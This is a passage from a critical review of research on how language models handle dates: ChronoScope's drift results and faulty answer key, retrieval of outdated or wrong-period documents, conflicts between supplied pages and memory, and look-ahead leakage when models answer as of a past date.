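If the trouble lies in carrying an unstated year forward, models should do better when the follow-up states the year. The paper asserts this several times, but none of its experiments takes a follow-up that omits the year and asks it again with the year included. The nearest evidence is a breakdown by family for Qwen in gold context, and it runs the other way:

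| Family | Follow-ups correct | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Interval reasoning | 0.675 | 0.005 |
| Distinct count | 0.486 | 0.004 |
| Carryover | 0.409 | 0.078 |
| Interval change | 0.379 | 0.006 |
| Temporal narrative | 0.172 | 0.075 |
| Scope switch | 0.027 | 0.187 |

Qwen got fewer than 3% of scope-switch chains right, even though they give the new year explicitly. It drifted more than twice as often in these chains as in carryover chains, where the year is only implied. In temporal narratives, 97% of the questions include a year, and Qwen still got most of them wrong.

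The comparison of stated and implied years is confounded, because a carryover question may ask about something that never changes, whereas a scope-switch question usually asks for a value that differs between two years. But trouble with implied context alone can't explain a score of 0.027.

One possible cause is that a small model may just repeat its earlier answer. In gold context, the correct answer for the first year is already in the conversation, and the follow-up asks for the same kind of thing. The reply would then be misdated because the model kept too firmly to the conversation's earlier period, which is nearly the opposite of losing it. If the first answer also happened to be the present-day one, the formula would count the repetition as drift. Counting how often the second reply repeats the first could show whether this happens.

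### Longer conversations

Atri and colleagues also report that errors build up as a conversation goes on. In gold context, drift rises steadily from 0.064 on the first follow-up to 0.097 on the fifth and later ones, while accuracy falls from 0.164 to 0.104.

These numbers don't fit the main results. Every model's overall accuracy in gold context is at least 0.234, and an average can't be higher than all the values that go into it. The breakdown must come from a different sample, but the paper doesn't identify the sample or the model. Qwen's accuracy on the last question of two-question chains in gold context is also inconsistent, at 0.481 in one table and 0.19 in another.

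Chain length is also mixed up with question type. In the table that gives 0.19, Qwen's accuracy on the last question rises from 0.13 in chains of three questions to 0.52 in chains of four and 0.63 in chains of five. The interval and counting families mostly have four or five questions, and many of these questions need only a yes, a no or a small number, which a model can often guess. Accuracy falls to 0.37 at seven questions and 0.21 at eight or more, and the only chains that long are temporal narratives, one of Qwen's worst families. So question type could explain both the fall and the earlier rise, which the researchers suggest comes from repeated exposure to one period.

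When models had to rely on their own earlier answers, they did get worse with length. ChatGPT-4's accuracy on the last question fell from 0.352 in two-question chains to 0.121 in five-question ones, as expected if early mistakes cause later ones, although here too the mix of families changes with length. The near-zero scores for whole chains should be read with care for another reason. Only one reply counts in a two-question chain, so a model that gets it right gets the whole chain right. ChatGPT-4 did so in 52% of two-question chains in gold context, yet its whole-chain score in that condition was only 6%. Both figures can be right only if two-question chains made up less than an eighth of the test, whereas they make up at least 85% of the benchmark. The researchers did sample each family and length separately, which favours long chains, so their overall scores describe a different mix of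 conversations from the benchmark's.

### Did the models know the right answer?

Before concluding that a model knew the answer but lost the year, evaluators need to show that it knew the answer. They can do this by asking each follow-up alone with the year included, such as "Who was the US vice president in 2011?", and examining drift only where the model answers correctly. ChronoScope has no such test for individual questions. Its questions-only condition removes the year along with the rest of the conversation.

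First questions state their year, but the paper doesn't report how often the nine models answered them correctly. The researchers left several other models, including Phi-4 and versions of Llama 3, out of the main results because they often failed the first question. A model that can't answer a dated question about one fact may well lack the answer to the next. In gold context, the researchers supply the first answer, so a model can reach the follow-ups without knowing it.

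Atri and colleagues point out that models do better on the last question than on follow-ups in general. They take this as evidence that models have the knowledge and can recover the right period by the end. However, the last question asks for something different from the earlier ones, so models may do better on it only because it tends to be easier.

They also argue that a reply matching the present-day answer is a correct fact used at the wrong time, but such a match shows at most that the model has stored the present-day fact.

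Models can also do badly on past facts when the question states the year. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions that named the year of a medical guideline, then switched that year from the latest version's to an older one's. Accuracy on the older versions was only 25% to 54% of accuracy on the latest. The questions did not depend on an earlier conversation, so forgetting one can't explain the drop. Either the models had stored less about old guidelines or they made poor use of the stated year, and both problems could also cause ChronoScope's errors.

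### Do stronger models drift more?

In the main results, the proprietary models drift far more than the open ones, even though they are more accurate. Atri and colleagues call this a "scale-drift paradox" and suggest that larger models hold present-day facts so strongly that a hint from the conversation can't override them.

There is a simpler explanation. A model can give the present-day answer only if it knows it, apart from lucky guesses, so

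$$\text{Drift} \approx \Pr(\text{knows the present-day answer}) \times \Pr(\text{gives it} \mid \text{knows it})$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a small model has learned the present-day answer to 10% of the eligible questions and a large model has learned it for 40%. If each wrongly gives that answer to 40% of the questions for which it has learned it, their drift will be 0.04 and 0.16, close to the real figures for Qwen and ChatGPT-4. The large model drifts four times as much, but it is no worse at keeping to the year. The benchmark is meant to test only how often a model wrongly gives the present-day answers it has learned, and estimating that rate requires asking for those answers separately.

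The paper's results also include exceptions to the paradox. ChatGPT-4 drifted less than the older and weaker ChatGPT-3.5 in all three conditions. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the open models, drifted about as much as Mistral-7B.

The gap between open and proprietary models is narrower in a second experiment. The researchers drew another 10,000 chains and had GPT-5 reword the questions, to check whether the fixed templates were causing the errors. They then ran both wordings. Here is drift in gold context for five of the nine models:

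| | Main sample | 10,000 chains, template wording | Same chains, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.042 | 0.086 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.084 | 0.194 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.222 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.197 | 0.201 | 0.203 |

Rewording had little effect on accuracy and raised drift for some models, so the templates probably do not explain the drift. Changing the sample, however, more than doubled drift for Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek even with the template wording, and Mistral now drifted more than ChatGPT-4. Llama and Gemma stayed below 0.04, but the average gap between open and proprietary models shrank from about 0.14 to about 0.09. Because the gap depends so much on which chains are in the sample, it is weak evidence for a general rule about scale.

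### A dead man in the Nazi Party

All of these scores depend on ChronoScope's own answers being right. In one of the paper's example chains, the first question is which political party Carlo Graaff was part of in 2022, and the answer given as correct is the Nazi Party. Graaff was a Free Democratic Party politician who sat in the West German federal parliament and died in December 1975. The follow-up is the same question about Horst Achilles "at the time", and the answer is again the Nazi Party, which the Allies banned in 1945.

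The question about Graaff comes first in the chain, so it isn't scored, but the one about Achilles is. In gold context, the model is given "Nazi Party" as the right answer for Graaff, and it earns a mark by repeating that answer. If it answers instead that the party no longer existed in 2022, it is marked wrong.

The error probably comes from how the program handles missing end dates. It treats a fact as true on any date between the fact's start and end, and it allows intervals with no end. If Wikidata records when Graaff joined the Nazi Party but not when his membership ended, the program will count him as a member in 2022 and every later year. The program also keeps only one answer for each subject and property, so it would have dropped any entry for the Free Democrats.

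A benchmark could avoid this by leaving out every open-ended fact, as Ammar Khodja and colleagues did, but that would also remove every current office-holder. It could instead close an interval when the person dies or the organization dissolves. For their questions about roles, Elbadry and colleagues used complete lists of holders and kept only years in which one person held the role throughout, so each question had exactly one right answer.

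Keeping only one answer per date can cause a correct reply to be marked wrong, even when the benchmark's dates are right. In another example chain, the question is which organization the Yemen Football Association belonged to, and the expected answers are the Asian Football Confederation for 1980 and the Gulf Cup Federation for 2016. But the association was still in the Asian confederation in 2016, so a model that gives that answer is marked wrong for a correct reply. If the benchmark's answer for 2025 were the Asian confederation, the reply would also count as present-day drift, because the formula checks that the present-day answer differs from the expected one but not that it was false at the time.

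It isn't clear how many chains have such faults. Graaff's chain is one of five in its table, and two others also look wrong. One places Borok in a rural settlement in Russia's Yaroslavl region but gives its country as Ukraine. The other puts Knatten in Indre Fosen in 2018 and in Holmestrand in 2020, although these Norwegian municipalities are more than 400 kilometres apart. Both chains seem to confuse two places with the same name. Five examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they were chosen as representative.

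Some questions are also unclear. In the benchmark, "Which organization was it a member of?" comes after a question about which organization Jaakko Astola worked for. Most readers would take "it" to mean the employer, but the expected answer, Academia Europaea, is about Astola. The question of whether Obama was president in 2017 has no single answer, because he left office on 20 January that year.

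Faults like these lower every model's accuracy and may partly explain why even ChatGPT-4 failed on more than half of the follow-ups. They don't explain all the drift, because in many chains the dates are presumably right and only one answer is possible, so a present-day reply there is a real mistake.

### Newer models

ChatGPT-4 was about three years old when the paper appeared in April 2026. Testing old models is common. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, most of them journal articles, and found that the median model tested in 2026 had been out for 531 days. More than two-thirds of that year's publications tested models at least a year old.

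As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published ChronoScope results for a leading 2026 model. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, used ChronoScope as one of four test sets for a system that stores dated events in an external memory, but the system's language model was Llama 3 8B, from 2024.

Newer models have had mixed results on related tests. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 in conversations where the user reveals details gradually, revises them, or changes the task. It compared each conversation with the same problem given in a single message, a control that ChronoScope lacks. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% relative to the single message, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost that much on a test of database queries. The changes weren't about dates, but a revised detail is much like a scope switch because the model has to replace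 the old value with the new one.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Four of the five models it tested correctly answered at least 69 of 70 questions with explicit dates, such as how many days lie between two dates or whether an event is already over. The fifth answered 57 correctly and almost always failed to recognize a date as past. In the main experiment, users came back to a conversation after a break, and the models could check a clock. The models did so in 157 of 168 replies to messages that gave no date.

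These models evidently detected that they needed the time. But after a break they need the current time, whereas in ChronoScope they need the year from an earlier question. Checking a clock would not help a model name the vice president in 2011, and could even make it more likely to answer Vance. The experiment didn't test facts about the past, so it doesn't show whether these models would make that mistake.

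Findings about language models often don't last. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim they fitted a trend over release dates to estimate how much of the original effect remained by September 2026, and they called the claim expired if a fifth or less was left. They found that 44% of the claims had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. One expired claim was that models give up correct answers when a user challenges them. Models still had trouble with instructions spread over several messages, but less than before.

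That last result is the closest to ChronoScope's subject, so a smaller but still measurable effect is a reasonable guess for current models, though only a guess. A model released in 2026 probably carries a year forward more reliably than GPT-4 did, but it can also recall more present-day answers, and these two changes push the drift figure in opposite directions. Rerunning ChronoScope would therefore be informative only with a check on which answers each model can recall and a corrected answer key, since the present key penalizes the correct answer that nobody belonged to the Nazi Party in 2022.

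## Does giving the model the right document settle which period applies?

ChronoScope tests what models can recall without documents. Many chatbots and search assistants can also look things up, which should help when the model hasn't learned a fact or fails to recall it. But a search may return a page on the right subject from the wrong year, or an authentic page that has gone out of date. When a page contradicts what the model learned in training, the model also has to choose between them.

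### Search matches meaning better than dates

Most retrieval systems use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A year or version number adds little to a passage's overall meaning, so it has little effect on which passages the system ranks first.

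*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. One of its components gained a setting called "bias" in version 2.1, with the default value "True". When the researchers asked for the default in version 2.0, which has no such setting, an ordinary retrieval system ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven. The pages for 2.1 to 2.5 scored highest because they describe the setting. A model that relies on those pages will answer "True", which is right for the later versions but wrong for 2.0.

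They solve this by restricting the search to the requested version before comparing meanings, which raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points over ordinary search. Besides software manuals, they tested their system on 355 versions of five amended UK Acts of Parliament. The method works only if someone has recorded which version each page belongs to and the question makes clear which version it is about.

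Others have tried to build time into the search itself. *MRAG* (2024) scores each passage separately for meaning and for time, and *TEMPS* (2026) adds information about time to an existing embedding model. *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (2026) found that current retrieval models do only slightly better than plain word matching when relevance depends on the order of events.

### A test with the right documents

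*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tests how models do when the search succeeds and they have the right documents. Its benchmark, TIDE, is built from 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025, mostly short orders that set things like duty rates. A new order typically states what it replaces and from what date, while the old order remains correct for the period it covered.

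A language model drafted 3,050 questions from timelines of these changes. Two customs experts checked every question and answer, accepted about 95% unchanged, and corrected or replaced the rest. There are eight types of question. Some ask for a value in a single named order, and others for the value in force on a given date. In "relative-time" questions, the model being tested has to work out the date. For example, one question gives the baggage allowance for airline crew as 300 US dollars under a policy of 2 June 2016, and asks what changed nine years later. The answer is that the government cut it to 150 dollars on 3 June 2025.

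Nine models answered the questions in three ways: from memory, with up to ten passages found by an ordinary semantic search, and with the full documents that contain the answer. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none of which is a leading model as of December 2026.

### How a wrong date scores zero

For free-text answers, three language models judged the date and the substance separately, and a program turned their majority verdicts into a score. If the expected answer contains one date, the scores are:

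| | Substance right | Substance wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Date right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Date wrong | 0 | 0 |

If the expected answer contains $n \geq 2$ dates and the reply gets $m$ of them right, it scores $0.5 \times m/n$, plus another 0.5 if all the dates and the substance are right. The main results count only full scores.

One question was when Bangladesh's Advance Rulings Rules 2016 came into force. The expected answer is immediately upon issue, on 5 June 2016. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 5 June from memory and scored 1. When given the document, it answered immediately upon issue, but gave the date as 2 June and scored 0. Across all nine models, adding the correct document turned a right answer into a wrong one in 5.5% of cases.

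Sobhani and colleagues say that Gemini misread the date, which the document gives in the Bangla calendar. But Gemini quoted it as 19 Jaishtha 1423, which was 2 June 2016, so at least the conversion was right. Another possibility is that an official signed the notice on 2 June and the government published it on 5 June. Legal texts often have several such dates. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that a legal database must record both when a rule has effect and when the official system recorded it, and that the date a rule enters into force can differ from the date it starts to apply. A scoring rule this strict depends on having chosen the right date.

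### What the correct documents fixed

GPT-5.2 had the best overall result. Here is the percentage of its answers that earned full marks on five of the eight question types, with its average over all eight:

| | From memory | With search | With the correct documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right order, code or date from four options | 69.6 | 84.5 | 91.9 |
| Value in a single named order | 41.8 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
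| Value in force on a given date | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Relative-time questions | 11.1 | 32.4 | 59.7 |
| Question preceded by a false statement about the rules | 1.8 | 21.5 | 26.7 |
| Average of all eight types | 35.4 | 57.1 | 68.5 |

On the two hardest problems, other models did better than the scores in the paper's abstract. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 68.0% of relative-time questions, compared with 59.7% in the abstract, and the open model Kimi K2.5 correctly answered 27.6% of questions containing a false statement, compared with 26.7%.

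Documents helped most when the answer was in one place. For questions about a single named order, search worked as well as providing the full documents. Answering a relative-time question requires both the order from the starting date and the one that later replaced it, and a search that returns ten similar passages can easily miss one of them.

The baggage allowance shows how much a document can correct. It rose from 100 dollars to 300, then fell to 150. When the models had to order these changes from memory, all nine put 150 before 300, as if allowances only rise. With the documents, eight of the nine got the order right.

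Even with the correct documents, 29% of answers across all models and questions were wrong. Better search can't fix these errors, because the models already had the text they needed.

### Right substance, wrong date

On questions with dates in the expected answer, 35% of answers from memory had the right date but the wrong substance, and 2% had the right substance but the wrong date. With the correct documents, these shares were 20% and 10%. Wrong substance with the right date was therefore still twice as common as the reverse, which contradicts Sobhani and colleagues' conclusion that the main remaining error "flips" from meaning to date.

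The figure for right dates from memory is probably high partly because models can calculate some of the dates. When a question asks what happened six years after June 2016, the scoring requires only the year, and a model can work out 2022 without knowing any customs law. We should also expect some of the rise in wrong dates, because a model can't attach the wrong date to the right rule until it has found the rule.

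Neither figure counts misdated answers as defined here. If a model says the crew allowance was 300 dollars in 2025, the answer is misdated, because that was the allowance from 2016 to 2024. TIDE would classify it as having the right date but the wrong substance. TIDE's other category covers answers with a real value but the wrong start date, such as one that gives the new allowance correctly but says it began in 2024. Counting misdated answers would require checking whether each wrong value had been in force at another time.

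### Noticing that the supplied text is wrong

Scores are lowest on questions that follow a false statement. One follows the claim that a 2017 notification set out concessions for making LED lamps under the Customs Act 2023, and asks whether it did. The expected answer is that it didn't, that the notification was about mobile phones, and that the lamp concessions came in 2022 and moved to the new Act in 2024.

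Sobhani and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that models follow a confident false statement over the official text. But in a separate count of answers from all nine models when given the correct documents, only 16% adopted the false statement and 66% gave the official value. The average full-marks score in the same condition was about 21%.

The scoring rule probably explains much of the gap. The answer "No, that notification was about mobile phones" correctly identifies the error but would score zero, because the expected answer contains dates that the question doesn't ask for. The 26.7% therefore likely understates how often models identify that the supplied statement doesn't apply. When answering from memory alone, models did adopt the false statement in 65% of cases, and the documents made a large difference to that rate.

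### Documents from the wrong period

In TIDE, the false statement appears beside the right document, but a model may instead have only a page from another period. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 models with facts about countries, athletes, companies and other organizations. In one test, the model gets a question about a past date, such as who was US president on 11 July 2007, along with a true but irrelevant paragraph about the present, such as one on Trump's election in November 2024.

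Here is how four of the models did, in per cent of questions:

| | Right, no document | Right, present-day document | Present-day answer, no document | Present-day answer, present-day document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.5 | 26.6 | 2.6 | 64.2 |
| Phi-4 | 47.8 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 77.9 |

Without a document, these models rarely gave the present-day answer to a question with a past date. When given a present-day paragraph, Qwen and Phi-4 usually did. Llama hardly ever copied the present-day value, so this failure isn't inevitable in large models.

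The reverse test paired questions about the present with paragraphs about the past. Across the five models that Zhu and colleagues compared directly, accuracy fell by an average of 18% (about 10 percentage points), against 48% (about 25 points) when questions about the past came with present-day paragraphs. The researchers conclude that models recognize old text more easily than text from after the date in question.

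GPT-4o wrote these paragraphs to be closely relevant. Real passages from a Wikipedia search lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points compared with no document. Many of these passages were irrelevant, and for three of the four models they lowered accuracy less than the relevant text from the wrong period did.

*EvolveBench* also includes questions that can't be answered because of their date, such as who was US president in 1712 or who will be in 2050. The correct reply is "Unknown", which GPT-4o gave to 98% of these questions when the date was in the past and 99% when it was in the future. Phi-4 scored 22% and 96%, and Llama 3 8B scored 62% and 2%. These scores should be read alongside accuracy on ordinary questions, because a model that always replied "Unknown" would get 100% on the unanswerable ones.

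### When a document stops being true

Removing the dates from the present-day paragraph raised the share of present-day answers from 15% to 40% for GPT-4o and from 64% to 88% for Qwen. So the models do use such dates, but the dates were far from enough for Qwen, which still gave mostly present-day answers when they were included.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected and studied 317 reversals of official advice in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. In 2024, for instance, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, which had for four decades required judges to defer to government agencies. An older document that describes the rule is authentic and was correct when it was written.

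On medical questions that each model had answered correctly without a document, one outdated document made Llama 3.1 8B wrong on 30% and Qwen 2.5 7B wrong on 37%. Telling the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge raised these error rates to 66% and 75%, though a model that follows such an instruction is partly doing as the user asked. One outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5, a newer model, had right.

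They then took 50 outdated documents and changed only the date of the question. The old answer is right if that date falls while the advice was valid, and wrong if it falls later. They measured

$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{expired}}$$

where $R$ is the share of replies that give the old answer. A model that ignores the date gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. With only the dates of the document and the question, Qwen 2.5 72B got 0.12 and Llama 3.1 70B got 0.14. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, they got 1.00 and 0.94. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved much less, to 0.42 at best.

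Ahmed and colleagues see this as a gap between having information about time and using it. But the first version of the prompt left out necessary information, because someone who reads a 2015 guideline in 2022 can't tell from those two dates whether it still holds. A model would have to remember the later change, and the test did not require that it did. The experiment does show that large models can apply a validity interval almost perfectly when the prompt includes one.

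Real searches usually return several pages. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gave models the current date and the date of each document, and told them to prefer recent information. Adding outdated passages to current ones still lowered performance by at least 20%. With only outdated passages, the models did worse than with no relevant passage, because they gave confident wrong answers instead of saying "I don't know".

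### When the page disagrees with memory

A newer page will often contradict what a model learned in training. Hossain and colleagues studied conflicts between two stored answers, but here one answer is in the prompt. A sensible reader would consider whether the fact can change. A page reporting that the baseball player Juan Soto has joined the New York Mets is believable because players change teams. But a reader who remembers that he was born in Santo Domingo should reject a page that gives his birthplace as Havana, since birthplaces don't change.

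In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested whether models reason like this. They took 2,380 facts from Wikidata that changed in 2025, after the training cutoff of nearly all their models, and a similar number of stable facts. They paired each changed fact with a true, newer paragraph that the model should accept, and each stable fact with a false paragraph that it should reject. They prompted the models to evaluate the paragraph critically and decide whether to answer from it or from memory.

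The researchers also tried adding today's date and the model's cutoff to the prompt, and then an instruction to consider whether the answer changes over time. Here is the percentage of right answers for three of the models:

| Model | Facts and paragraph | Standard prompt | With dates | With dates and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | changed, true | 80.5 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | stable, false | 11.4 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
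| GPT-OSS-20B | changed, true | 51.5 | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | stable, false | 27.6 | 26.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | changed, true | 63.7 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stable, false | 33.6 | 34.4 | 33.9 |

A model that always copied its answer from the paragraph would get nearly 100% on the changed facts and nearly 0% on the stable ones. Qwen came closest to this pattern. The two GPT-OSS models followed fewer false paragraphs but also rejected or missed more true ones. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to come from how readily they accept any paragraph, and less from how well they distinguish true paragraphs from false ones.

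Some of the wrong answers on stable facts occur because the model never learned the fact, such as where Soto was born, and so has no basis for rejecting Havana. Without a paragraph, GPT-OSS-120B got 57% of the stable facts right and Qwen got 43%. With the false paragraphs, they got 34% and 11%, so the paragraphs also replaced many correct answers that the models could have given.

Prompting did not improve accuracy on the stable facts, but GPT-OSS-20B gained 20 points on the changed ones. Wallat and colleagues therefore understate their results when they say that prompting led models to mention change more often but did not improve accuracy.

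They also used another language model to judge the models' written reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning identified whether the fact could change in 79% of the stable cases and 91% of the changed ones. The model used this to decide whether to accept the paragraph in 63% of the changed cases but only 3.5% of the stable ones. So it often wrote that a birthplace can't change but didn't use this to reject a false one. Its reasoning noted a conflict in only 42% of the stable cases and 20% of the changed ones, although the researchers say that larger models have largely solved this earlier step of detecting a conflict.

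### A real citation for the wrong period

When a model answers "True" to the question about PyTorch 2.0 and cites the manual for version 2.1, the source is real and the quotation may be exact. De Martim argues that legal research tools with document search now tend to fail in this way, citing real laws that were not in force on the relevant date, whereas earlier chatbots invented court cases. The argument is based on how such tools work and on earlier studies, and the paper doesn't measure how common each error is.

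A misdated answer taken from a supplied document is little evidence of what the model has stored. A misdated answer from memory suggests that the weights hold the other period's fact, but a model can copy a value from a document about something it never learned. It may also have stored the right answer, as the models in the experiments on outdated advice had. Asking the same question without the document is a simple way to check what the model has stored.

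The usual checks also work less well, because a reader who opens the cited page will find the claim there, and a program that tests whether the source supports the answer will pass it. It is unclear whether the answer is a hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definition, because it agrees with the page but conflicts with the version named in the question, and both are part of the input.

The most direct fix is to repair the search system and its records. A first step is to prefer newer documents, which Ahmed and colleagues found reduced overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the recorded dates were accurate. Wrong dates could make the system favour the outdated page. Even with perfect dates, preferring the newest page works only for questions about the present. Someone who asks about the 2018 baggage allowance needs the order from 2016, and the one from 2025 will give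 the wrong answer.

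## Can a model answer as of a past date without using later knowledge?

The questions so far specified the time an answer is about. A user can also specify the time from which the model should answer, for example by asking for a forecast "as of" March 2020. In Reichenbach's terms, the user moves the speech time into the past. Economists and investors do this to find out what someone could have predicted at the time, so an answer that uses later facts is invalid even if those facts make it accurate.

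*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives an example in which a factually correct answer counts as wrong. The researchers tell a model that its knowledge ends in 2018 and ask in which year Tokyo will host the Olympics. The right reply is 2020, the year planned at the time, although the pandemic moved the Games to 2021. The answer "2021" isn't misdated, because the Games did take place that year, but nobody could have known it in 2018.

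Each fact therefore needs a date when it became known, as well as a validity interval. If $k(f)$ is when people could first verify fact $f$, and $c$ is the date the user has set, the model may use only facts with $k(f) \leq c$. US economic growth in the first quarter of 2020 is a fact about January to March, but the government first published a figure at the end of April. *Total Recall* (2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that models often recall release dates accurately, but on any given day a model is likely to treat at least one unreleased figure as already available.

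### How memory passes for skill

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, and told it to use only knowledge from before that year. The model gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified. Those votes on Finland's membership took place in March 2023, after the cutoff, and Finland joined in April.

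Forecasters are usually scored with the Brier score,

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Gemini scored a perfect 0. Suppose that an expert who followed the rule said 80%. The expert would score 0.04, so the Brier score puts the forecast that broke the rule ahead of the one that kept it.

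Gemini did worse when it had not memorized the outcome. One question was whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. Gemini estimated a 67% chance, based on the usual rate of signing. No country signed, so its score was 0.45.

Two questions are too few to show much, but Li and colleagues compared nine models on 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some were resolved before all the models' cutoffs and the rest after them. Telling the models to ignore later knowledge closed only 48% of the gap in scores between the two sets. The remaining gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length. Human forecasters' scores on the two sets differed by 0.011, so the newer questions were probably not much harder.

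In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue that no score can separate skill from memory once a model has seen the outcome. Let $\theta$ be the actual model's weights, and $\theta_t$ the weights that the same training would have produced from text up to time $t$. A researcher wants $F(q; \theta_t)$, the answer that the model with weights $\theta_t$ would give to question $q$, but observes $F(q; \theta)$. If the two differ, the observed answer has look-ahead bias. A correct forecast from $\theta$ could come from skill or memory, and a poor one might come from a model that has memorized the outcome but answers as if it had not.

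### Measuring the leak

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, call the use of later facts "temporal leakage" and measure it on four tasks:

- predicting a large technology company's share price a year ahead
- giving the exact date of an unexpected event that lies a week, a month or a year after the assumed date
- stating five facts about a Wikipedia topic as of a past year
- listing notable computer science papers published before a date

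For prices and events, the researchers first asked each question without a past date and kept only those the model answered correctly. A forecast counted as a leak if it came within 3% of the real price or gave the exact date of the event. When asked to predict, as of December 2021, Apple's share price a year later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 129.93, which was exactly right.

| Leakage, % | Basic prompt | Told to use nothing later | Asked to check its answer |
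|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices: GPT-4o | 86.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Share prices: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6 | 43.9 | 26.0 |
| Share prices: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Event a week later: GPT-4o | 67.3 | 38.0 | 34.1 |
| Event a week later: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3 | 26.7 | 2.7 |
| Event a week later: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4 | 97.7 | 20.0 |

The lowest rates for share prices may involve no leakage at all. If yearly changes in a share's price have a standard deviation of about 35%, even a good forecast made without later knowledge will land within 3% of the real price about 7% of the time. With the instruction, GPT-4o stopped giving the later price, but its forecasts also became useless. Their average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from 72 dollars to 491, more than most of these shares cost.

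Leakage was lower for events further from the assumed date. For GPT-4o with the instruction, it was 38% for events a week after that date and 3.5% for events a year after. Some of this leakage may be due to the test itself, because the questions are contradictory. In one, the model is told to assume that it is 11 January 2012 and then asked when the *Costa Concordia* "ran aground", which happened two days later. Only declining counts as correct, but the question could reasonably be read as a request for the actual date.

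On the publications task, 66% to 82% of lists written with the basic prompt included a paper from after the date, and the instruction didn't help overall. These rates sound worse than they are because one late paper is enough to fail a whole list. In an average list, 33% to 42% of the papers were late, below the 50% that Liu and colleagues treat as a natural baseline.

They also report that accuracy rises with leakage on the Wikipedia and publications tasks, but their comparisons between models don't support this. On Wikipedia topics, Claude leaked the most and was the least accurate. Accuracy there counts only claims that the old version of the page supports. The Brier score more clearly rewards leakage.

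Newer models still leak later knowledge when answering as of a past date. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the event questions with gaps of 1, 14 and 30 days. Average leakage was 22% for GPT-5.4, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a one-day gap, each model leaked on 44% to 50% of questions.

### A stored fact in the wrong frame

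When a model starts giving present-day answers in a conversation, it may never have learned the older ones. That possibility matters less here because the model only had to leave out the later fact, and using that fact shows that the model had stored it, unless it guessed correctly.

The event questions show this most clearly. GPT-4o was told that it was 11 January 2012 but dated the shipwreck to 13 January 2012. It had both dates, so it needed no further knowledge to determine that the shipwreck was still in the future. The model therefore failed to apply the date it was given, though the contradictory question may have contributed. The lists of papers are less clear, because a model can have information that a paper was important in 2016 without having information that it came out in December.

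Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, took 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B had dated correctly. They told the model that its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. It correctly said no in 72% of cases. When it first had to restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their years, the figure rose to 90%. The prompt added no facts about the events, so it must have changed how the model used the knowledge it already had. But "no" was always the right answer, so a prompt that made the model say no more often would also have raised the score.

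### Trading on the past

Investors backtest a trading strategy by running it on past data. According to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), when the strategy uses a language model, the returns often collapse once the test goes beyond the period the model knows about. To keep the model from using later knowledge, researchers rely on the developer's stated cutoff, ask the model what it knows, or tell it to answer as of a past date.

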